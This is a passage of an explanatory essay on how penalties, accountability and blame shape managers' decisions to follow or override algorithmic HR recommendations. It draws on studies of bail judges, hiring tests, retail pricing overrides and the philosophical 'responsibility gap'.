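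In the model, the software and the person each have information the other lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra penalty for a mistake made against the advice grows, the person follows the advice at least as often, and decisions get no better and usually worse, because the person's own information affects fewer of them. In some settings, the person would decide better with no advice.

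One of their examples can be adapted to decisions about pay. The manager's information about an employee is represented by a number between 0 and 1, and the software's information by another. The two numbers are independent, and every value is equally likely. A raise is the right decision if they add up to at least 1. The software recommends a raise if its own number is above 0.5, and the manager sees the recommendation but not the number. Either the manager or the software, deciding alone, would be wrong 25% of the time. The thresholds above give the following results for this example.

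| How sure she must be to override | Override rate | Overrides that are right | All decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 20.5% |
| She never overrides | 0% | – | 25% |

Without a penalty, the manager and the software together make half as many mistakes as either would alone. When the penalty raises the threshold for overriding to 90% certainty, nearly two-thirds of that gain is lost. The share of overrides that are right rises from 75% to 95%, but only because managers stop making the less certain ones. A director who looked only at the overrides might mistakenly conclude that the penalty had improved managers' judgment.

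McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the advice to account for this problem. If people are especially afraid to contradict one kind of recommendation, the software should give it less often. The software can also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. This withholds some information but leaves people free to use their own when it is most useful.

### Judges who had someone else to blame

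A penalty for bad overrides raises *o*. A recommendation can also lower *f*, because a person who follows bad advice can blame whoever issued it. The best evidence for this is *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013.

After an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money bail to leave jail before trial. The officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, which a points checklist classed as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, so judges received new advice based on the same predictions.

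Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, subtracting the difference between them before the law. By this measure, release without money bail rose by 6.2 points from a base of 16%, or about 40%.

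The law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that they had already been doing so in about 80% of cases, and allowing for the rest reduced the effect to between 30% and 40%. As another check, she looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges need little help to see that such people are low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

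Overriding the recommendation took the judges almost no effort. They only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", meaning that the defendant may run away. Albright's explanation is that the law changed who would take the blame. She told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, some of the blame may now go to the legislature. In the threshold model, if *o* is 1 and *k* is 0, lowering *f* from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.

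Albright's results make it unlikely that judges were mainly responding to new information about risk, but she did not measure blame. Judges may simply have respected the wishes of an elected legislature. Greater adherence also does not mean that they decided worse. The state wanted fewer people in jail and chose its cut-off accordingly. The law covered all defendants with fewer than 14 points, whereas a recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have covered only those with fewer than 4.

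An HR department can influence managers in the same way without improving the predictions, for example by lowering the flight risk at which the system proposes a raise. Managers also resemble judges in that only some of their mistakes are visible. Nobody finds out if a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, or if a manager gives a retention raise to someone who would have stayed anyway. But if the manager declines the raise and the employee leaves, everyone can see the mistake. With dismissals, a manager who keeps an employee against the software's advice will have to explain any later failure, but nobody will know whether an employee she dismissed would have improved.

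The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to managers. Bail judges decide quickly about strangers, and a judge who makes a wrong decision may lose an election. A manager usually has better evidence about her own staff, but the person who reviews her decisions also sets her pay.

### Answering for accuracy, procedure or agreement

A manager may be accountable for whether her decision was right, how she reached it, or whether she agreed with the software. These kinds of accountability have very different effects on whether she checks the advice at all.

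Suppose she thinks a recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong. Checking it would cost her 0.2 and reveal the right answer. She checks only if her expected saving from checking, shown in the last column below, is above 0.2.

| She answers for | What costs her something | How sure she must be to override | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1 for any mistake | 50% | 0.15 |
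| Accuracy | 4 for any mistake | 50% | 0.60 |
| Procedure | 1 for any mistake, and 0.1 for any decision she can't show she checked | 50% | 0.25 |
| Agreement | 1 for any mistake, and 0.5 for any override | 75% | 0.075 |

Accountability for accuracy or procedure makes checking worthwhile and leaves the threshold at 50%, because it applies equally to accepting and overriding. Accountability for agreement raises the threshold and makes checking less worthwhile, since the manager would be penalised for acting on any error she found. Houston's goal for the departure of low-scoring teachers was accountability for agreement. A company that already penalises bad overrides could bring the threshold most of the way back to 50% by penalising bad acceptances equally. In the example with *o* at 4 and *k* at 0.5, raising *f* from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold from 90% to about 56%.

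The earliest experiments on this used simulated flights. In *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, Skitka describes students monitoring an aircraft's gauges with a computer aid. She told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the two conflicted, the students still followed the aid about four times out of six. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would help. People accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report.

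Later results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify enemies in a simulated combat task with the help of software that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the worse software made more mistakes, unless they were accountable for their performance. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

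Accountability may also help less when a manager knows what her audience wants to hear. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. A manager who receives a recommendation from HR knows what HR thinks. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) similarly warns that people who anticipate a third party's preferences may make worse decisions. A reviewer who wants honest reasons could therefore ask for them before revealing her own opinion or the software's recommendation.

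Better results after a penalty is introduced don't prove that managers are checking the advice more carefully. If the advice is usually right, they will make fewer mistakes just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, compared four ways of presenting AI advice. The share of decisions in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%. This difference came from how often people followed the advice, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

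### Paying people to think for themselves

If a penalty for overriding makes people too compliant, a company could try rewarding independence. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if it was their own. The last group earned the same 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for their own correct answers only when the AI was unsure.

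| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus for any independent answer | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The general bonus made people far more independent and slightly less accurate. Many chose to work out the answer themselves, then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Some presumably agreed with the AI, but several said they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus worked better, mainly on photographs where people had something to add to the AI's answer, but participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer photographs.

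A target for overriding would therefore be no better than a target for agreeing. The targeted bonus would be difficult to copy in HR. The company would need software that can identify which of its recommendations are uncertain, and someone would have to check whether each decision was right, which is immediate for photographs but may take years for a promotion.

### How people adapt to being counted

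Managers can also satisfy a tracking system through symbolic compliance, which means appearing to do what the organisation wants without changing how they decide. Pachidi and colleagues (2021) studied a sales organisation that introduced an algorithm its salespeople didn't want. The salespeople pretended to go along with it, which unintentionally helped the company adopt it fully. A manager who quietly ignores recommendations while praising them in meetings runs the same risk, because her superiors will take her praise as evidence that the system works. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges also use algorithms symbolically, relying on risk scores partly to manage their own legitimacy.

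Under a comply-or-explain rule, the easiest way for a manager to adapt is to reuse a stock explanation. After a few overrides, she learns which sentence HR accepts and pastes it in every time. Her *k* might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, which in the earlier example lowers her threshold from 90% to 82%. She can then use more of what she knows, but the recorded reasons become worthless to anyone trying to improve the software. Kentucky's judges could similarly give the same two-word reason for any defendant.

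Amazon had this problem with a simpler measure. Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company aimed to have over 80% of its developers using AI tools weekly. It then ranked developers by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Some ran unnecessary AI tasks to raise their counts, and Amazon scrapped the scheme within the month.

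Amazon measured how much people used AI, not whether they followed its advice, and the pointless tasks mostly wasted computing power. A manager who games an adherence target affects other people's pay and jobs. She might accept a doubtful raise for one person so that she can decline another's without missing the target. She could also lower someone's performance rating before the pay review so that the software never proposes a raise she would have to refuse, much as Poland's caseworkers chose interview answers that produced the profile they wanted.

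*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that such effects are part of record-keeping itself. It builds on Philip Agre's observation in the 1990s that a computer can track an activity only after people have reorganised it into units it can record. Accountability capture is the paper's term for what happens when an organisation reorganises work to keep records for accountability, and people then adjust their behaviour to the records.

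At the insurance company, this would begin when HR decided what to record about a pay decision. It would choose "accept" or "override", an amount and a reason code, and require managers to submit their decisions in that form by a deadline. A manager who used to talk to her director before settling on a raise might now submit her decision first and have that conversation afterwards, if at all. HR would then analyse the log, notice something suspicious and add another field. Chappidi and colleagues describe a similar cycle with office attendance. Employees whose companies tracked their entry badges began "coffee badging" (tapping in, staying briefly and leaving), and Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

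In a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, Chappidi and colleagues found that 58 thought record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (KPIs are performance targets), then reversing them after the audit. The survey covered records of all kinds, and most participants had five years' experience or less, so it can't show how often managers falsify their reasons for overrides, but it does suggest that companies should expect some managers to do so.

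### The case for a penalty

A manager may also override good advice for bad reasons. She may want to reward a friend, or she may give everyone 3% every year because she always has. Let *b* be the private benefit she gets from overriding. She will then override if

*p* > (*o* + *k* − *b*) ÷ (*o* + *f*).

If *f* and *o* are both 1, *k* is 0 and *b* is 0.6, her threshold is 0.2. She will override some advice that she thinks is probably right, which will harm the employees she doesn't favour. Requiring her to justify each override would bring the threshold back to 0.5 if it raised *k* to 0.6, because that would cancel her private benefit.

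The company can't observe *b*, so it must impose the same requirement on managers who have no favourites. Their threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the company would lose much of what they know. Reviewing who gains and loses from a manager's overrides is a better way to find favouritism, since it puts little burden on managers whose overrides show no sign of it.

Another argument for penalties is that even honest managers may be overconfident. The model uses the manager's own estimate of *p*, which may be far too high. If managers who feel 85% sure that a recommendation is wrong are right only 40% of the time, a 90% threshold for overriding prevents more mistakes than it causes. Research on bail decisions gives some reason to fear this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm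 when they overrode it. Before penalising overrides, an employer should therefore find out how often its own managers are right when they disagree with the algorithm.

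## Are managers who override the advice usually wrong?

The main justification for tracking overrides is that managers who reject good advice make worse decisions. A large study of hiring supports this, though only for recruiters filling low-skilled jobs. In retailing, where researchers could calculate how overrides affected profit, some overrides raised it and others lowered it. Employers will find it harder to judge their own managers' overrides, because they never see what would have happened if the managers had decided differently.

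### Recruiters who hired against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2017, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) studied 15 companies that used the same test to hire for the same kind of job. The researchers could not name the job, but it resembled data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. An algorithm scored each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low), using the answers that had best predicted how earlier workers turned out. About 48% of applicants scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies encouraged recruiters to consider the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred.

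The test contained useful information. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for differences between places and dates. Hiring with the test increased the time people stayed in the job by just over 25%. That mattered to these employers because they paid to train workers for the first several weeks, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

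Nobody had logged the recruiters' overrides, so Hoffman and colleagues inferred them from who applied and who got the job. They counted an "exception" whenever a recruiter hired someone while a better-scored applicant in the same pool went unhired. Because some pools offer more chances to do this than others, they divided the count by its maximum:

exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible in that pool

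Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. She has hired the yellow applicant ahead of the five remaining greens, which counts as five exceptions. If she had hired two yellows, each would have gone ahead of six greens, making twelve exceptions, the most possible. Her exception rate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%, but half of her hires went against the test. So the study's average exception rate of 22% does not mean that 22% of hires were overrides.

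The data covered 445 recruiters, who made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants after the test was introduced. Recruiters who departed from the test more often, and so had higher exception rates, hired people who left sooner. A rate one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher was associated with 6% less time in the job, or roughly six days for a typical worker. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

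### Why the researchers suspected bias or error

A recruiter might hire a yellow applicant because the interview revealed something the questionnaire missed. She might also do it because they support the same football team, or because she overrates her ability to read people. Hoffman and colleagues put both possibilities into a model in which a recruiter values each applicant at

(1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*,

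where *a* is what the applicant is worth to the company, *b* is whatever else attracts the recruiter, including her own mistakes, and *k* is the weight she gives it. If *k* is zero, she departs from the test only when she knows something useful. Recruiters who know more will then make more exceptions and also better hires. The data showed the opposite, so the researchers concluded that many exceptions came from bias or error.

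This comparison is much fairer than IBM's, which compared attrition between managers who followed its advice and those who did not. Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location, with similar numbers of applicants and similar shares of greens and yellows. But they did not randomly assign who could make exceptions, and they could not see job offers, so if every green applicant turned an offer down, a recruiter who then hired a yellow would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely to happen.

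Results for recruiters who make many exceptions don't show how often a single exception is wrong, so the researchers also looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out no difference. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The evidence that recruiters chose badly is therefore fairly good when they picked a red applicant, but weak when they picked a yellow over a green. Even this comparison may make the test look better than it is, because recruiters presumably went back to the passed-over applicants they liked best.

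### Is a good hire one who stays?

Tenure is a sensible measure for an employer that loses half its recruits within about three months, but it is less convincing as a general measure of a good hire. People sometimes stay because no one else will hire them, and an ambitious recruit may do excellent work and leave early for a better job. The researchers also gave the test an advantage by judging recruiters mainly on tenure, since its supplier advertised it as a way to reduce turnover.

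They partly addressed this with data on output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked, for 62,427 workers at six of the companies. If recruiters were giving up some tenure to get more productive people, those with high exception rates should have hired faster workers, but there was no sign that they had. However, green applicants were not detectably faster than red ones either, and the extra exceptions had no clear effect on output. They did lead to people leaving sooner, and the company had to train replacements. Output per hour measures how much someone does, not how well, so a call handler who takes longer because she solves the customer's problem would look less productive.

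Tenure would be a worse measure still for a promotion, since a bad supervisor who stays for ten years may drive out everyone else.

The recruiters also knew much less than most managers who receive talent recommendations. They had met the applicants only briefly and generally did not supervise them afterwards, and the jobs involved no teamwork. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' own information may be more valuable in skilled and complex work. They cite a study by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, which found that managers' discretion over performance ratings was valuable in a high-skilled service profession.

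### Overrides with a price tag

A retailer can test overrides by stocking the same part in one branch but not in another, then comparing sales. A similar test would be difficult with staff.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with an American car parts retailer. The company's software suggested removing slow-selling products from its shelves, but the merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of the suggestions. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the experiment ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

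The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% on products new to the market. The software has little sales history for new products, and independent shops see few early sales because owners go to the dealer for parts while their cars are under warranty. But the merchants could ask the manufacturers' suppliers what dealers were buying. The overall result was negative because most of the products were older, and the software already had plenty of data on those.

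Merchants did better in a later experiment. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which still worked out what to stock. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The paper's web appendix shows that nearly all the benefit came from the 20% of products that earned the most. On some low-margin products, the changes slightly reduced profit.

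The difference may be because the second group of merchants corrected the software's inputs and left the calculation to it. The insurance manager might likewise do better to enter "leaving in the summer whatever we pay him" and let the software recalculate than to come up with her own figure for the raise. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

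The fashion retailer Zalando tried to predict which overrides would be good. Its software sets prices, and managers who specialise in one type of clothing can lower them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked these overrides by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the software's price. They then blocked some of the overrides at random without telling the managers. The first experiment included only the half of overrides predicted to do worst, and blocking them significantly increased profit.

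In the second experiment, the company blocked every intervention on a random selection from about 650,000 products. This had no significant effect on profit, because it stopped good decisions as well as bad ones. Blocking the better half of managers' decisions reduced profit. The managers' one obvious weakness was that they set the same discount in every country, while the software could vary it. The experiments lasted only about two weeks, so they could not show whether an early price cut prevented a build-up of unsold stock later.

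### Why good software still meets resistance

Zara's managers had a financial reason to follow good advice but often ignored it. The company's software recommended price cuts during clearance sales, and a controlled trial in Belgium and Ireland by Caro and Gallien (2011) found that it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara later gave the software to the managers who set prices for whole countries. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the 2010 winter sale, these managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

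Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. Before the software was introduced, they had reduced prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and many evidently still did. Cutting prices clears the shelves, but a shop can sometimes earn more by keeping prices up and leaving a few shirts unsold. The managers' pay rose with revenue, so favouritism or self-interest is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have stuck to their old rule and focused on remaining stock, which was easier to see than lost revenue.

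Zara tried to increase adherence to the advice by redesigning the screen. It first showed managers how much of the stock's full-price value they had recovered, which made no clear difference. It then added last year's figure for the same week, and adherence in the franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points. Revenue also improved over the period, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not show that adherence caused the improvement, and they did not calculate what any individual override gained or lost. Their study is better evidence of why managers override advice than of how often they are wrong to do so.

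An override may also reflect someone else's wishes. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM magazine article by Choi, Forker and two colleagues, describes another car-parts retailer, where managers overrode about 48% of stocking recommendations. The researchers judged that in 38% of all decisions managers had overridden the software when they probably should not have, so nearly four in five overrides were probably mistakes. Managers did better on new products and products with unpredictable demand. They did worse under pressure from independent shop owners, who wanted to spend less on stock. In 37% of their overrides for those shops, managers stocked less than the software proposed, compared with 7% for shops the company owned. A personnel manager can face similar pressure from an employee who complains loudly about his pay, or from a director who favours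 a particular employee.

If these results carry over to personnel, managers should add most when the software has little data to learn from, as with a recent recruit, a newly created job or a change in someone's private life. They should add least when they apply a habit to a familiar case. But employees, unlike brake discs, can become discouraged when software marks them for removal, and it may take longer to judge a personnel decision than the few months a shop needs to find out whether a part sold. The 2025 experiment is the most encouraging of these studies for managers, but it concerns spare parts, so it cannot overturn the finding about recruiters.

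### The outcomes a company never sees

Suppose the insurance company uses a test to help hire claims handlers. In 100 cases, its managers pass over the applicant the software recommended and hire someone else. For two imaginary versions of the company, the table shows the share of people hired who were still there after a year, and the share of passed-over applicants who would have been if they had been hired instead.

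| Group | Can the company see it? | Managers chose well | Managers chose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended and hired | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Hired against the advice | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Recommended but passed over | No | 50% | 75% |

The company's records are identical in both versions. They show that people hired on the software's advice stay longer than people hired against it, which makes the managers' overrides look like mistakes. But in the first version, the managers noticed something wrong with the applicants they rejected. Only 50 of those applicants would have stayed, so the overrides left the company with ten more lasting employees. In the second version, the overrides left it with fifteen fewer. To judge the overrides, the company would have to compare the second row with the third, but it has no record of how long the rejected applicants would have stayed because they work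 elsewhere.

A raise similarly hides whether the employee would have stayed without it. Suppose the company gives 100 employees with a high flight risk a raise of $8,000 each, and ten of them leave within the year. If 40 would have left without the raises, the company has kept 30 people. At $40,000 to replace each one, it has saved $1.2 million by spending $800,000. If only 12 would have left, it has kept two people and saved $80,000 for the same $800,000. In both cases the log contains 90 accepted recommendations followed by an employee who stayed, and counting them all as successes would overstate what the raises achieved.

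The raises also make it hard to judge the prediction. If the model gave each of these people a 40% chance of leaving and only 10% left, its prediction would look too high, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the raises.

### Advice that makes itself true

A raise can stop a prediction from coming true, but other recommendations help make the prediction come true. If software marks someone as having low potential, her manager may give the demanding projects to other people. Three years later she has achieved less, so the label looks accurate.

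Suppose the software labels 1,000 equally able employees at random, half as "high potential" and half as "low potential". Anyone who gets a demanding project has a 30% chance of promotion within three years, and anyone who doesn't has a 10% chance. If managers always follow the labels and give these projects to everyone in the "high" group and no one else, about 150 of the "high" group and 50 of the "low" group will be promoted. The labels will seem to have identified people who were three times as likely to succeed, but the difference comes entirely from the projects.

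Now suppose managers ignore the label for 100 people in the "low" group and give them demanding projects. About 30 of them are promoted, the same rate as in the "high" group. The company can learn that the labels are worthless only from these overrides, so it would never find out if managers always followed the labels. Real overrides are weaker evidence, because managers would probably choose the most promising people with low labels.

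Individual managers can fail to learn how reliable the advice is, for a related reason. *Is your machine better than you?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she acts. If she decides against a biopsy, she may never know whether the patient needed one. Each result changes her trust in the machine, and her trust affects which recommendations she acts on next.

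They prove that under some conditions she never makes up her mind about whether the machine is better than she is, and keeps regularly overruling it without ever ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe that it is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a summary from the researchers' business school, points out that people who keep overriding a machine may therefore have no particular dislike of machines. These people's jobs may not give them the evidence they need to judge the machine.

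In hiring, too, a manager who rejects a recommended applicant doesn't learn whether the software was right, while one who hires an applicant the software marked down soon finds out. The model assumes that the person tries to make the best choice in each case and doesn't experiment to learn. Most people would want a doctor or a manager to behave that way, but a company can run experiments across many managers at once.

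### How a company could find out

A randomised trial like the one IBM could have run, with advice for some managers and none for others, would show whether the advice helps overall, but not whether overriding it does. The company would need about 1,000 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly attrition from 14% to 10%. It would need more if it assigned whole teams, since people in a team often leave for the same reasons. Employees whose managers get no advice may miss raises, which is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the advice works. The company can limit this by randomising only the order in which departments receive the software.

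A cheaper method is to hide a random sample of the software's recommendations from managers. The company can then see what managers decide without advice and how often they would have agreed with it anyway. It still won't learn how the rejected options would have turned out. Some information is too important to hide. If the software finds that a woman earns less than the men who do the same job, her manager should not have to wait until the trial ends to hear about it. The company should tell managers that it is withholding some recommendations, or they may assume that nothing is wrong when they don't receive one.

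The most direct test is to settle close cases by lottery. When the manager and the software prefer different applicants, and both are good enough for the job, the company chooses between them at random. The car-parts retailer and Zalando did roughly this with their products, and it would fill in the missing row of the hiring table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% of hires still employed after a year, the company would need about 350 disputes decided for the manager and 350 for the software. A large call centre could collect that many, but a firm that hires 20 people a year would need decades. The result would also apply only to close cases, and a manager's strongest reasons for overriding may arise in other cases.

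If two applicants are equally good, a lottery is arguably as fair to them as anyone's hunch. It is much harder to justify for a dismissal, where the loser already has the job and may need it to pay a mortgage. A training place or a small bonus would be better suited to a lottery, because the company can offer it to the other person the following year. Zalando did not tell its managers what it was doing, so that they would not change their behaviour, but a company could hardly keep that secret when the decisions are about staff. A manager would have to explain to her analyst why he got no raise, without knowing that a random number had reversed her decision.

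In a blind second review, another manager looks at a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first manager's decision, and says what she would have done. The sample has to include acceptances as well as overrides, because reviewing only overrides would miss bad advice that managers followed. The review changes nobody's pay or job unless the company acts on the result. Each case might take half an hour, so 200 would take about 100 hours.

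A second opinion can still be wrong, especially if both managers rely on the same unfair performance ratings. The reviewer may also not know the fact that justified the override. For example, a reviewer reading the insurance analyst's file may well recommend the raise if the manager has kept the analyst's plans out of it.

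## Who is to blame when the advice is followed, and when it is ignored?

When a company finds that a decision about an employee was a mistake, it still has to work out whether anyone is to blame. A manager can make a bad choice without being at fault, and even a careless choice can turn out well. Other people also shape the decision before it reaches her.

Suppose the insurance company needs a new team leader for claims. The software recommends the handler who closes the most cases. The manager has twice seen him shout at a trainee, and partly for that reason she is inclined to promote the woman who trains new starters. Under company policy, managers should normally follow a recommendation but may override it if they give a reason.

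| Who | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The recommendation, the factors listed for it, and the two outbursts | Which of the two people to promote |
| HR department | The vendor's warning that the model predicts poorly for people who have never led a team | What managers see on the screen, from which HR left out the warning |
| Executive | That the software is sometimes wrong, but nothing about either candidate | The policy on following recommendations |
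| Vendor | How the model did in tests, but nothing about the outbursts | How the model works and what customers hear about its limits |

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the usual test of moral responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse her if it was deliberate or negligent.

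**The manager follows the advice, and it is right.** The handler gets the job and leads the team well, so there is no harm to answer for. But if the manager approved him without considering the outbursts, she took a risk with the trainees and was lucky. HR was also lucky that its failure to give a warning did no harm this time, but it may matter at the next promotion.

**She follows the advice, and it is wrong.** The handler bullies the trainees and two of them resign. The manager knew about the handler's outbursts, the one fact that should have made her hesitate, and she could have acted on it. HR knew the model was weak at this kind of promotion but didn't tell her, so she trusted the advice more than she should have. The executive made overriding the advice slightly harder but left it possible. The vendor gave an honest warning and could not have known about the shouting, so it is hard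 to see what it did wrong. If the manager had never seen the outbursts, she would be much less to blame, but HR would be just as much to blame.

**She ignores the advice, and it was right.** The trainer gets the job and cannot organise the work. The handler would have done it well, though the company would rarely find that out. The manager had relevant evidence and made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. HR's omission did not contribute, because the warning would only have made her more willing to override the advice. Possibly nobody is to blame, but she would be to blame for the same result if she had promoted the trainer because they were friends.

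**She ignores the advice, and the advice was wrong.** The trainer does well, and the manager deserves credit for using information that nobody else had. HR's omission is as bad as before, because a manager who had not seen the outbursts would probably have promoted the handler.

The manager had the same information in all four cases. If she considered it in the same way each time she followed the advice, her decisions were equally good or bad, whether or not the handler turned out to be a bully. Philosophers disagree about whether such luck should affect how much we blame someone. A company that wants better decisions has a practical reason to ignore luck when assigning blame, because punishing a manager for a sensible risk that turned out badly teaches her to avoid such risks.

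### Could it be nobody's fault?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She has to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
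3. Often no human expert can supervise it, because it works too fast, has information she lacks, or would not be worth using if the operator had to pay her as well.
4. Society will not give such machines up.

If these claims are all true, there will be more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Another is a program that diagnoses lung cancer and sometimes alarms healthy patients. Matthias considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

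The third premise holds only in part, because the insurance company does have an expert, the manager. She can check the recommendation against what she has seen of the handler, but she cannot check the pattern that the software found in thousands of careers. Calling her the decision-maker does not give her the knowledge that the first premise demands. The second premise fits the promotion less well. If the vendor updates its model once a year, the model stays the same between updates, and the vendor can measure how often it is wrong.

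Critics reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because the people who design a system and impose it on others remain answerable for it. Somebody chose the software, and somebody told managers to follow it. They knew, or should have known, that it would misjudge some people, and they could have tested it, limited its use or warned managers about its weak spots. They must therefore answer for its mistakes, even though they could not have predicted whom it would misjudge.

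Matthias partly anticipates this. He says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not rule out error in a particular lift, and so does not help decide who is responsible. But responsibility does not usually require that much foresight. As Thompson points out, an executive can be responsible without having foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, provided that mistakes of that kind were likely and the executive should have known it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, which is a large part of what his critics want.

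The reply works better for answerability than for blame. Suppose the vendor tested the model carefully, HR passed on every warning, the executive let managers override freely, and the manager had never seen the handler lose his temper. The handler gets the job and turns out to be a bully. The company owes the trainees an explanation and some help, but perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Careful managers also promoted bullies before they had software to advise them. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that people in this debate often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about responsibility. Someone who uses "responsibility" to mean blame may find a gap where someone who uses it to mean a duty to explain finds none.

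### Too many people with a part in it

The promotion also raises what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result. This problem arises in any large organisation, with or without learning machines. *Uncovering the gap* argues that, for individuals, the responsibility gap reduces to this older problem, unless we accept that a group can itself be a responsible agent. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that all four remain barriers now that software learns from data.

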